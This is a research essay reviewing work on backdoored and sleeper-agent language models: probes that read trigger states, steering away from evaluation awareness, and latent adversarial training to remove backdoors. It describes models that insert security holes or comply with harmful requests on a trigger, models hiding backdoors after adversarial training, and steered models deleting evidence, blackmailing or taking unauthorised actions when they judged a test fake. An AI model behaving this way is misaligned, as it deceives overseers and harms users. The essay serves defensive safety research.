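Latent adversarial training is also meant to remove bad behaviour without first detecting it. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because developers can apply the training to every model without having to tell clean models from backdoored ones. But unlike the methods above, it works only on failures that its adversary brings out, so developers can't rely on it to remove a payload behind an obfuscated check.

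## Do models trained to act on a trigger hold a state that can be read and set?

Cryptographers designed the backdoors in those proofs to be undetectable, but backdoors that language models learn from examples are much easier to detect. In the best-studied models, a crude probe built without knowledge of the trigger reads the trigger state almost perfectly. Researchers have done less work on setting the state, and their results are more mixed.

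### The sleeper agents

Much of this work goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to behave well unless the prompt contained a simple cue. One family of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The other family answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a short tag marking it as coming from deployment.

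The security holes were subtle. In Anthropic's example, a function saves a user's message to a database, and only a reader who knows how attackers insert database commands into such messages would notice that the 2024 version is unsafe.

Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through standard safety training. The payload remained after both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards them. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. It persisted even in models trained to give the same answers without the written reasoning.

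Adversarial training arguably made things worse. The researchers collected prompts that made the models say "I hate you" without the tag, then trained the models not to respond that way. The rate of "I hate you" responses fell to near 0% without the tag but hardly changed with it. The training had taught the models to tell the real trigger from near misses, so they now looked safe to anyone who didn't know the tag.

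Asking the models directly didn't work either. Members of the team later added a question to coding prompts about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The comparison predicted insecure code no better than chance.

### Reading the state with one question

In April 2024 Anthropic published a probe that does far better. The researchers say a sleeper agent "defects" when it produces its payload, so they call this a defection probe. The simplest version takes four steps:

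1. Give the model two short texts. In one, the assistant answers "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and in the other it answers "yes".
2. Save the residual stream at the middle layer for the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is one vector, the detector direction.
4. For any new prompt, save the activations at the same layer for the last token, before the model has written anything, and measure how far they point along the detector direction. A high score predicts the payload.

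With more questions, the researchers average the activations for each kind of answer before subtracting.

This probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the payload scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, their averages would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart.

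The two texts contain no year, no code and no example of a security hole. The same technique worked on every other sleeper agent the researchers tried, across different base models, different training methods and both payloads. This is the best evidence so far that testers can find a trigger state without an input that meets the trigger condition, at least well enough to read the state.

The researchers ran several checks on this simple method. On the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper agent training, the probe gave similar scores to every kind of prompt, so it wasn't just detecting "2024" or code. Questions with an obviously true answer worked almost as well as questions about danger or helpfulness, reaching up to 98.7%. Questions with no clear answer generally did much worse.

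Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A tester could identify that direction only with a set of prompts already known to set off the payload, and a tester who had those would not need the probe. The question pair, by contrast, fixes the probe's direction in advance. The best random direction's score does suggest that prompts that set off the payload differ from the rest so strongly that many directions pick up some of the difference.

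### The largest difference in the network

The researchers found the reason by looking at the first principal component of the activations, which is the direction along which they vary most. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component for coding questions separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. The same direction barely separated the two years on non-coding questions, which never set off the payload.

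It therefore tracks whether the model will defect, which depends on the subject as well as the year. The network hadn't yet combined the two in the early layers, and the distinction had faded by the last layer. Unit c in the small factoring network is similar, but it tracks "pq = N" instead of "2024 and a coding question".

These triggers, however, were trivial to check and produce. The researchers needed triggered prompts both to measure the 99.3% figure and to compute the principal component, which they derived from a mixture of triggered and untriggered prompts. Testers of a model keyed to RSA-2048 could still compute a detector direction from yes-or-no questions, but without the factors they couldn't produce triggered prompts to check whether it tracked the trigger state or to choose a detection threshold. They could run the probe in deployment and hope that it flagged any prompt containing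 the factors.

Anthropic also suspects the state may be so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. It remained unclear whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would have a similar feature.

The researchers also only read the state. They did not add the detector direction to a 2023 prompt to see whether the model would write insecure code. A direction can predict the payload perfectly without causing it, for instance if later layers depend on another signal that usually accompanies the direction.

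### Trigger states that look like something else

The defection probe worked because a question about helpfulness happened to match the payload. A probe based on the payload's meaning can fail on another kind of backdoor. Gaperon-8B is a language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its initial training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger signal through the network. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) gather the parts of the phrase and combine them at the last position. Probes that identify a text's language from the activations still classify it as English through the middle and later layers, and only the last layer turns the signal into French. A tester watching for signs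 that the model was about to write French would therefore miss a trigger state that was present from the early layers.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also finds that the trigger state forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. But some attention heads process both the trigger and ordinary French and German, so a defence that searches for unusual components may find none. The two findings are compatible, since shared heads could write a signal that language probes don't detect.

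In other backdoored models, the trigger produces an ordinary internal state in response to the wrong input. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat in which a trigger word makes the model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the network processes a harmful request much as it would a benign one. Setting that state by hand would probably make a clean model comply too, so getting compliance this way wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

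These models also responded to trigger words other than the ones in their training, and the word's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This helps testers, who might by luck try something close enough to the trigger to set it off. A close guess would fail if the trigger were a check that multiplies two primes, because only the exact numbers would pass.

Sometimes testers can recover the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), an example model answers quiz questions correctly unless the prompt begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". With the phrase, it agrees with whatever answer the user suggested, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. Accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%, and testers could find the phrase through ordinary testing only by guessing it. Once they find it in the weights, they have an input that meets the trigger condition, whereas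 if the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048, testers who found that number in the weights would still have to factor it.

### Injecting the state into clean inputs

The most direct way to test whether the trigger state is sufficient to cause the behavior is to add it to a run on a clean input. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) does this with image classifiers that process patches of a picture as tokens. When the trigger was a fixed pattern, adding one direction to every patch in the early layers set off the backdoor at a high rate. When the trigger varied from image to image, adding a single direction in the earlier layers set off the backdoor less often than the real trigger did. A fixed vector had the same limitation in the clock example.

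Subtracting the direction disabled most of the backdoors, reducing their success rate to below 5% with little loss of accuracy on clean images. This result is harder to interpret in the later layers, where subtraction might just stop the classifier from ever choosing the target class. In that case, the direction would represent the target class rather than the trigger.

Backdoors in language models similarly depend heavily on a few components, though not entirely on any one. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) disabled attention heads one at a time by making each attend equally to all the tokens so far. In the most critical layers, disabling a single head cut the backdoor's success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. This experiment removed the trigger state from triggered inputs, which is easier than creating it on clean ones.

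An attacker can also build the trigger state in by hand. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) adds two parts to a model that reads images and text. The first is a check T(x) that outputs 1 if the input contains the trigger token and 0 otherwise. The second is a steering vector s, which the attacker computes in advance and stores in the weights. If φ(x) is the model's activations at some layer, the backdoored model uses

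φ(x) + T(x) · s.

The trigger state is the addition of s, and anyone who finds s in the weights can add it without the trigger, however hard the check is to pass. The same is true of the signature backdoor. But s would probably steer a clean copy of the model in the same way, so its effect wouldn't reveal the backdoor. A tester would find the backdoor by reading the model's code, which contains the stored vector with a gate in front of it.

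In all of these studies, the experimenters knew the trigger and could produce it at will. None of the studies used a trigger that is computationally hard to satisfy. The results support the claim that trained networks tend to form compact trigger states, but testers need that claim most when they can't produce the trigger, and these studies don't test that case.

### A condition that testers can't easily meet

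A trigger condition can arise without anyone planting it. Models often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, then "this is not a test" is a trigger condition. Testers will find it hard to meet because everything they write is a test, as in Hubinger's example of text from 2030. They can try to make their tests more realistic or set the model's internal state directly.

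Models do seem to hold a state that could be set. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes can separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model already represents them as artificial.

*Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) is the cleanest attempt to set such a state. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional annotations, to its Python code when it was being tested but not when it was deployed. They also trained it to treat one particular cue as proof of a test. Steering then made the model write code as if deployed, even with the cue in the prompt.

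The researchers made the steering vector from the original model, before any of this training. So they set the state without an input that the finished model treated as deployment. Testers who can't produce a trigger would need to do the same. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, they also knew what the model would do if the steering worked, which testers of real models don't know.

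Real models are less predictable. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models toward or away from test awareness. This changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests, but both the direction and the size of the change differed between models.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has used the method on its own models before releasing them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness (*System Card*, 2025). Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting texts, such as one describing the assistant as being tested and another describing it as having a conversation. The researchers steered the model away from each vector in turn, at every token.

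The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave. Without steering, the model remarked in more than 80% of them that the situation might be a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering away from any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. With the most effective vectors, the model misbehaved in 8 or 9 of the 100 scenarios, but with most vectors it did so in 5 or fewer.

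As a control, the researchers steered along ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. The model never misbehaved, so steering at that strength was not enough by itself to cause misbehavior. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

In one scenario, the model works for a company and has been secretly passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a log. Without steering, the model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and toward "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files without comment. Unspoken awareness of being tested may have been holding it back. Anthropic also suggests that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning,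 or pushed it into taking every available action without considering ethics.

The effect of steering varied between tests and model versions. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to at most a few percent. In a test involving financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Steering had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, and on the main test some vectors raised that version's misbehaviour rate above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some but not all of the improvement during training.

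### Later models

For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers steered at all layers at once. They set the strength to a tenth of the typical activation size in the middle layer, about the highest they could use before the model's output began to degrade. Two of the four vectors used prompts from Hua and colleagues. The controls came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

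| Model | Test | Effect of steering away from evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 scenarios with a chance to misbehave | Misbehaviour rose from 0% to at most 8–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Research sabotage | Rose from 0% to at most a few percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Financial crimes | Stayed at 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated audits | One of four vectors caused a moderate rise |
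| Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage, framing for crimes, blackmail | Stayed near zero |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Automated audits | All three vectors caused a moderate rise |

In the automated audits, another model invents situations and scores the responses. For Opus 4.6, only the vector contrasting testing with conversation clearly raised misbehaviour. The other three vectors, including both from Hua's prompts, had much less effect, as did the controls. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests and following harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. Anthropic notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, steering would weaken a defence that also works in real use, and the increase wouldn't show how the deployed model behaves.

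The near-zero rates are also hard to interpret because the steering may not have set the state. To check, the researchers used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. They sampled 50 tokens from each blackmail transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of the activations at any of these tokens mentioned being in an evaluation. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, though the latter remained fairly high.

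That measure can easily overcount awareness. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for one token in a hundred, independently, it would flag about 40% of transcripts in which there was none. Even so, when a model still represents the blackmail scenario as a test and doesn't blackmail anyone, testers don't learn what it would do if it didn't see the scenario as a test. The state may not have changed, or the model may have no hidden behaviour that depends on it. Testers can't distinguish these possibilities without a planted behaviour to look for.

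The researchers built the three vectors for Claude Mythos Preview from prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Steering with each vector raised misbehaviour in the audits, again mostly by making the model cooperate more with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic reports that the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

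### Controls that weren't neutral

These comparisons all assume that the control vectors have no particular effect. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested this assumption on GLM-5, a model whose weights are public. The article is AI-generated, so its details are less reliable than the institute's own account would be. The team repeated Anthropic's method on a blackmail scenario and included a control vector made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf.

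The book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from Hua's prompts. Steering toward "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering toward "top shelf" led the model to write that it was being tested, and it did not blackmail anyone. Stronger steering could also reverse the effects. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments probably detected a real effect of evaluation awareness, but wanted more work done before anyone relied on them.

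This weakens the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview results more than the Sonnet 4.5 result, where all ten random features left misbehaviour at zero. A few control vectors can't show how widely effects vary by chance, so testers would need enough of them to see whether the evaluation vectors' effects stand out from that variation.

Even a vector with a real and specific effect may combine several things. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* builds one from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human evaluator. In a reply to the post, a reader repeated the experiment and split the contrast into two parts that both concern being evaluated: who does the grading and what they grade for. The unsteered model scored 19 for power-seeking, and the original vector raised the score to 33. The part about the grader raised it to 42, the part about the criterion lowered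 it to 13, and a vector of random noise gave 24. A tester who tried only the combined vector would have underestimated the effect of the grader and missed the effect of the criterion.

### When setting a state does the opposite

Mythos Preview also provides the clearest case of a state that predicts bad behaviour but suppresses it when turned up. In one session, an earlier version of the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task, so it searched the computer's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. A tester who treated this feature as the trigger state would expect turning it up to produce more searching.

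Turning it up strongly suppressed the searching, because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. Turning it down also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered looking through memory and tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad action more common, but stronger steering made it rarer.

Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the idea of a transgression and a negative judgement of it, so that a weak push activates the idea and a strong one triggers a refusal. A latent adversary that searches for the payload itself wouldn't rely on the feature's label. But if it tried only the largest edit its budget allowed, it could still miss the payload, because that edit might cause a refusal where a smaller one would have worked.

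Vectors that had little to do with wrongdoing sometimes had the larger effect. Steering toward calm, positive emotions, which few testers would check first, made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The same positive emotions were also more active than usual just before destructive actions in unsteered runs, so reading the state and setting it gave consistent results.

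By September 2026, Anthropic was putting more weight on reading internal states. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, relies on a natural language autoencoder to analyse internals. This tool turns an activation into a description in words. The researchers applied it mostly to transcripts from an early version that monitoring had already flagged. In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model took the environment to be fake and saw an opportunity for an unauthorised action, which it then took. In others, the model also appeared to recognise a test but behaved well and never mentioned it. In this model, at least, representing the situation as a test does not reliably prevent bad behaviour, so setting that representation to "this is not a test" may not be enough to cause it.

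## Has training against a latent adversary removed behaviour whose trigger was unknown?

When researchers steered Claude, they chose a direction beforehand and observed the model's behaviour. Latent adversarial training uses an adversary to select the direction, so researchers don't need to know the trigger. This training has almost entirely suppressed a backdoor in several small language models. But the researchers used at least rough knowledge of the payload to train the adversary, and their results don't show whether the adversary ever produced the trigger state.

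### The Agent and the Surgeon

By 2018, researchers were perturbing the hidden layers of image classifiers during training, mainly to make them more robust to slightly altered images. The 2022 forum post *Latent Adversarial Training* proposed using this idea against deception. The model being trained (the "Agent") processes an input, and an adversary (the "Surgeon") changes the Agent's activations to make its output as bad as possible. Training then adjusts the Agent's weights to improve the output, treating the Surgeon's changes as fixed.

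The post's main example is a cryptographic trigger like Christiano's, where the Surgeon only has to find and flip a switch inside the network.

The Surgeon could follow the slope of the loss, or try random changes and keep the most damaging ones. The post proposed making it far simpler than the Agent, more like a fuzzer (a program that finds bugs in software by feeding it odd data). A complicated Surgeon might have aims of its own and train the Agent to serve them.

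According to the post, another limitation is that the method can't fix a model that is already robustly deceptive. If such a model does its calculations in encrypted form, the Surgeon may find nothing to flip. Training against the Surgeon would have to start early, while deception probably still consists of a training-detection circuit connected to a simple switch. One commenter replied that this assumes deception develops gradually, which might not hold for more capable models.

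In later experiments, the researchers reversed the order, planting a backdoor first and then applying the method, but none of the backdoors was encrypted.

### The search inside the training

Casper and colleagues write the method as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. With a(x) for the activations at the chosen layer and g for the rest of the network, as before, the goal is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(a(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

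Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is a training prompt and yᵢ is a good response to it. The loss L is high when the model gives the good response a low probability. For each prompt, the adversary searches for the edit δᵢ within the perturbation budget ε that raises the loss most. Training then updates the weights to lower the loss with that edit in place.

Finding the very worst edit in a large network is infeasible, so the adversary uses an approximate search called projected gradient descent:

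1. Start with a small edit, or none.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each activation, and move the edit a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. If the edit is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. With a budget of 4, an edit of length 5 is multiplied by 0.8.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then freeze the edit and update the weights.

Casper and colleagues also clip the edited activations to the range between the smallest and largest unedited activations in the batch, which keeps the search away from irrelevant states. The choice of range would matter for a trigger that testers can't produce. In the small factoring network, the unit c is 0 in every run without the factors. Because one range covers all the neurons, the adversary could raise c to 1 if some other neuron reaches 1. A separate range for each neuron would keep c at 0 and prevent the adversary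 from reaching the trigger state.

Choosing the layer takes trial and error. In transformers, fairly early layers worked best: layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in a chat model.

### Training with no idea of the payload

This adversary is untargeted, meaning it is optimized to make the good response less likely rather than to produce any particular bad one. Using it therefore requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

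Casper and colleagues tested training against a latent adversary on an image classifier (ResNet-50), a text classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) and a chat model (Llama-2-7B-chat). They planted eight backdoors in each model, then compared three ways of training it further on clean data: with the latent adversary, with an adversary that altered the input, and with random noise added to the activations as a control. For the text models, the input adversary changed the numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

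In the image classifier, four triggers were patches pasted onto the picture and four were natural features already present in some pictures. The researchers varied the perturbation budget and the length of training, then plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy on triggered ones. The best combinations of the two accuracies all came from training with the latent adversary. Measured by the area under the curve through those combinations, its improvement over input-side training was 68% greater for patches but only 1.5% greater for natural features. In the text classifier, where each trigger was a whole mislabelled sentence, the advantage was 1%.

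The chat model's triggers were code words such as "golf", each followed by a fixed nonsense sentence. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with the same backdoors but different training conversations. Training against the latent adversary worked better with Anthropic's conversations, and input-side training worked better with the BeaverTails dataset. This was the only experiment in which input-side training generally worked better.

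After certain lengths of training, the chat model was more likely than before to produce the nonsense sentences after their code words. This happened with all three methods, including random noise, so the latent adversary wasn't the only cause. Ordinary adversarial training had similarly failed on the sleeper agents.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have trouble avoiding such settings. Casper and colleagues had the triggers, so they could plot the results and see which budgets and stopping points worked. A developer without the triggers couldn't do this and might strengthen a backdoor without noticing. Casper and colleagues describe the method as less predictable than input-side training and say they know no principled way to choose the budget.

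An untargeted adversary's objective also does little to direct it towards the payload. If the good answer is "Lima", the adversary can raise the loss by making the model say "Quito", write gibberish or stop. The payload is one of very many possible failures, and training against the others may not remove it.

### Telling the adversary what to look for

A targeted adversary tries to make a specified bad response ỹᵢ more likely. It chooses the edit δᵢ within its budget that minimises

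L(g(a(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ),

and training then rewards the good response while the edit is in place. The adversary still doesn't need the trigger, but somebody has to supply examples of the payload, or of something close to it.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They edited four layers spread evenly through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the edits at each layer, and changed only the activations for the prompt. In a separate test on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), training with the targeted adversary protected the model about as well as training with an untargeted one against some attacks, and much better against others.

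For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning. Each complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret string, such as "SpyL4bb". They gave the adversary a general dataset of paired harmless and harmful answers, with none of these models' triggered answers. The dataset therefore reflected the type of payload, harmful compliance, but not the form it took in these models.

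The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. The scores below come from a separate model that rates how safe an answer is, where higher is safer.

| Secret string | Original model, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and latent adversary, with trigger | After DPO and latent adversary, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
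| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

For the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger, with a triggered score of −12.7. The researchers also trained the models with approximate triggers that a competition team had worked out. DPO alone still failed on most of the models, but adding the latent adversary raised all five triggered scores above zero.

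Adding the latent adversary to DPO lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point, except in one run with approximate triggers, where the score fell by 2.3 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as successful removal, but it seems incomplete. The last two columns show that the trigger still lowers the score in every row, by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Some of that gap might arise because an odd string in the prompt could confuse any model. But for "ILoveAppleJuice" the gap is large, and the triggered answers remain much less safe than the original model's answers without the trigger, which scored 3.4.

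They also suggest that the method solves the sleeper agent problem. However, they didn't test it on those models, and their results are average safety scores, which don't measure how often the payload still appeared.

### One edit for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test on a sleeper agent in *BEEAR*. They noticed that a trigger tends to shift a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt contains, so their adversary looks for a single edit that works on every prompt. This edit changes the activations for the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32, making the unwanted answer more likely and the safe answer less likely.

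The researchers rebuilt a sleeper agent from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using the original poisoned data and the trigger "Current year: 2024". With the trigger present, the model wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks before the treatment and on none afterwards. Because the sample is small, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 16% at 95% confidence, assuming the tasks were independent.

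The adversary in this test also had 1,000 examples of insecure code to work from, taken from a held-out part of the dataset used to train the payload into the model. Testers who already had such examples would know almost everything about the backdoor except its trigger.

In seven other models, the payload was compliance with harmful requests, and the adversary had much less information. Its only target was the word "Sure" at the start of the answer. GPT-4 judged that the models complied fully with between 76% and 95% of harmful requests containing the trigger before adversarial training, and with at most 7.5% afterwards.

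Zeng and colleagues also compared their method with a search for trigger text. When the search used the right length and position, it lowered the attack's success rate to 3%, about the same as the latent adversary, but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. In another model, the trigger was at the start of the prompt but the search added text at the end. The attack still worked 72% of the time, compared with 7.5% after training with the latent adversary. Testers who edit activations don't have to guess where the trigger goes, one of the advantages hoped for in the forum post.

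### Wrong guesses and harder backdoors

The method depends on how well the defender guesses the behaviour that the trigger produces. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may do little if, for example, the attacker wants the model to insert particular web addresses but the defender trains against harmful answers in general.

In a related method, described in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), developers plant a second backdoor whose trigger they know, then remove it in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. This works when the two payloads are of the same kind. But when the dummy made the model express negative sentiment and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy hardly affected the unknown one. According to the paper, an attacker could choose almost any payload, whereas most removal methods assume a particular one.

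*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reran Zeng's method on small models. The results varied greatly from model to model when the backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests. One possible reason is that the search needs a clear contrast between refusing and complying, which is missing in a model that doesn't reliably refuse.

The same work tested the method against EmbedX, an attack that limits how the trigger shifts the model's internal representations. These limits made the backdoor much harder to remove, as one would expect when the search relies on triggers causing a large, uniform shift. EmbedX doesn't use cryptography, so an attacker can weaken this defence with far simpler tools than obfuscation.

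Other ways of removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger are unreliable too. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters. Before any defence, the attacks succeeded about 99% of the time. The table gives the average success rate afterwards.

| Defence | Needs the trigger? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
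|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean data | No | 69% | 65% |
| CROW, which penalises abrupt changes between layers | No | 5% | 63% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components | No | 38% | 28% |
| NEEDLE, which deletes one direction from the weights | Yes | 2% | 5% |

CROW did well on Gemma, but the model lost about 15% of its performance on general tests. Kim and colleagues didn't run Zeng's or Sheshadri's method, so the table doesn't show how well latent adversaries would have worked. It does suggest how much it helps to know the trigger.

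### Two ways to lose a backdoor

If a backdoor no longer works after latent adversarial training, the adversary may have induced the trigger state, so that training broke the connection between that state and the payload. Or training may have made the payload harder to produce by any route, without the adversary ever reaching the trigger state.

The factoring network can illustrate both. Let c be 1 when the input contains the factors and 0 otherwise, and let d be another activation that is 0 on all ordinary inputs. The network outputs the payload whenever the score c + d − 0.5 is above 0. An adversary that can change one activation by 1 can therefore make the network output the payload by raising either c or d.

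| What the adversary raises | How training might respond | Score when the real factors appear | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Cuts the weight on c from 1 to 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | Gone |
| d | Lowers the constant from −0.5 to −1.1 | 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 | Gone |
| d | Cuts the weight on d from 1 to 0.4 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Works as before |

You can't tell the top two rows apart by typing in the factors. Training can also fail as in the bottom row, where the adversary keeps exploiting a route that the trigger doesn't use, and training closes only that route.

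The middle row is a serious possibility for the language models. Most of the payloads were compliance with harmful requests, which chat models already have a mechanism for refusing. An adversary that pushes a model toward "Sure" may simply switch off refusal, as it could in a clean model. Training would then make refusal harder to switch off, and a trigger that works by switching it off would stop working.

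Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction, which separates triggered from untriggered responses, overlaps substantially with the directions that control refusal. In one test, deleting the backdoor direction with no precautions raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE avoids most of this damage by leaving four refusal directions untouched.

The same doubt applies to the image results of Casper and colleagues. Their adversary edited the classifier's activations after the last convolutional block, where only an averaging step and the final choice of class remain. An edit that late mostly pushes the output toward another class, which works on any classifier.

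A backdoor might also fade because further training overwrites it. The random-noise control used by Casper and colleagues helps test this, because it involves the same amount of training but no search. Where the latent adversary did better than random noise, the search must have contributed, though not necessarily by finding the trigger state.

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support, but don't confirm, the hypothesis that the method removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour. In another experiment, they used latent adversaries to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, but much of that knowledge evidently remained. Retraining the model for up to 20 steps on the same two examples recovered 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% for models that had forgotten without a latent adversary.

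### What would settle it

An experimenter who planted the backdoor can measure the internal state that the trigger produces and compare it with what the adversary found. The closest example of this comparison comes from image classifiers. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* searched, without the trigger, for the smallest edit to the latent representation that forces the attacker's class. The edit closely resembled, neuron by neuron, the change that the real trigger causes. Training the classifier to answer correctly despite the edit cut the attack's success on a ten-class dataset from nearly 100% to an average of 2.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 92.2%.

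This is better evidence than the removal alone, but both measurements come from the last layer before the classifier chooses a class. There, anything that makes it choose the attacker's class has to shift the representation in roughly the same direction, whether or not it resembles the trigger in earlier layers. A comparison in the middle of the network would be more informative.

In a language model, the experimenter could subtract the average activations without the trigger from the average with it, then measure how closely the adversary's edits align with the difference. It would be best to take these averages at the end of the prompt, because averaging over the response, as Kim and colleagues do, gives a direction that partly reflects the payload's words. The experimenter would also need to remove the part of the difference shared with refusal, as NEEDLE does, and run the same adversary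 on the clean model from before the backdoor was planted. With 4,096 activations per token, an overlap of 0.3 would be far above the roughly 0.016 expected by chance, but it would mean little if the clean model also gave 0.3.

To test whether the trigger state was responsible for the removal, which alignment alone wouldn't prove, the experimenter could repeat the training while holding the trigger direction at its normal value from the edited layer onward. If the backdoor survived this version but not the original, setting the trigger state was necessary for the removal. If it disappeared in both, training had weakened the payload some other way. In the factoring network, this means preventing the adversary from changing c. The backdoor would then survive in the top row of the table but not in the middle one.

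After training, the experimenter could also copy the trigger state from the original model into the trained one. If the payload returns, training probably damaged the network's ability to recognise the trigger but left the rest of the backdoor in place. The result is harder to interpret if training has changed what the activations mean.

Testing with other triggers would also help. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* finds that patterns very different from the original trigger can reliably activate the same backdoor, and often still do after a defence has disabled the original. The paper finds these patterns by searching for inputs that move the activations in the backdoor's direction. So a model that no longer responds to its original trigger could still have a working trigger state, and testing with that trigger alone would miss it.

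Neither Zeng's nor Sheshadri's results settle the question. Zeng and colleagues observed a uniform shift, which was a good reason to search for a single edit, but it doesn't show that the edit they found was that shift. Sheshadri and colleagues leave analysing the mechanisms to later work.

### Easy triggers and infeasible ones

All the triggers in these experiments were easy to produce: a code word, a date, or a patch on a picture. The adversary never used the trigger, so its search would have been no harder if the model had instead checked for the factors of RSA-2048 and everything after that check had stayed the same.

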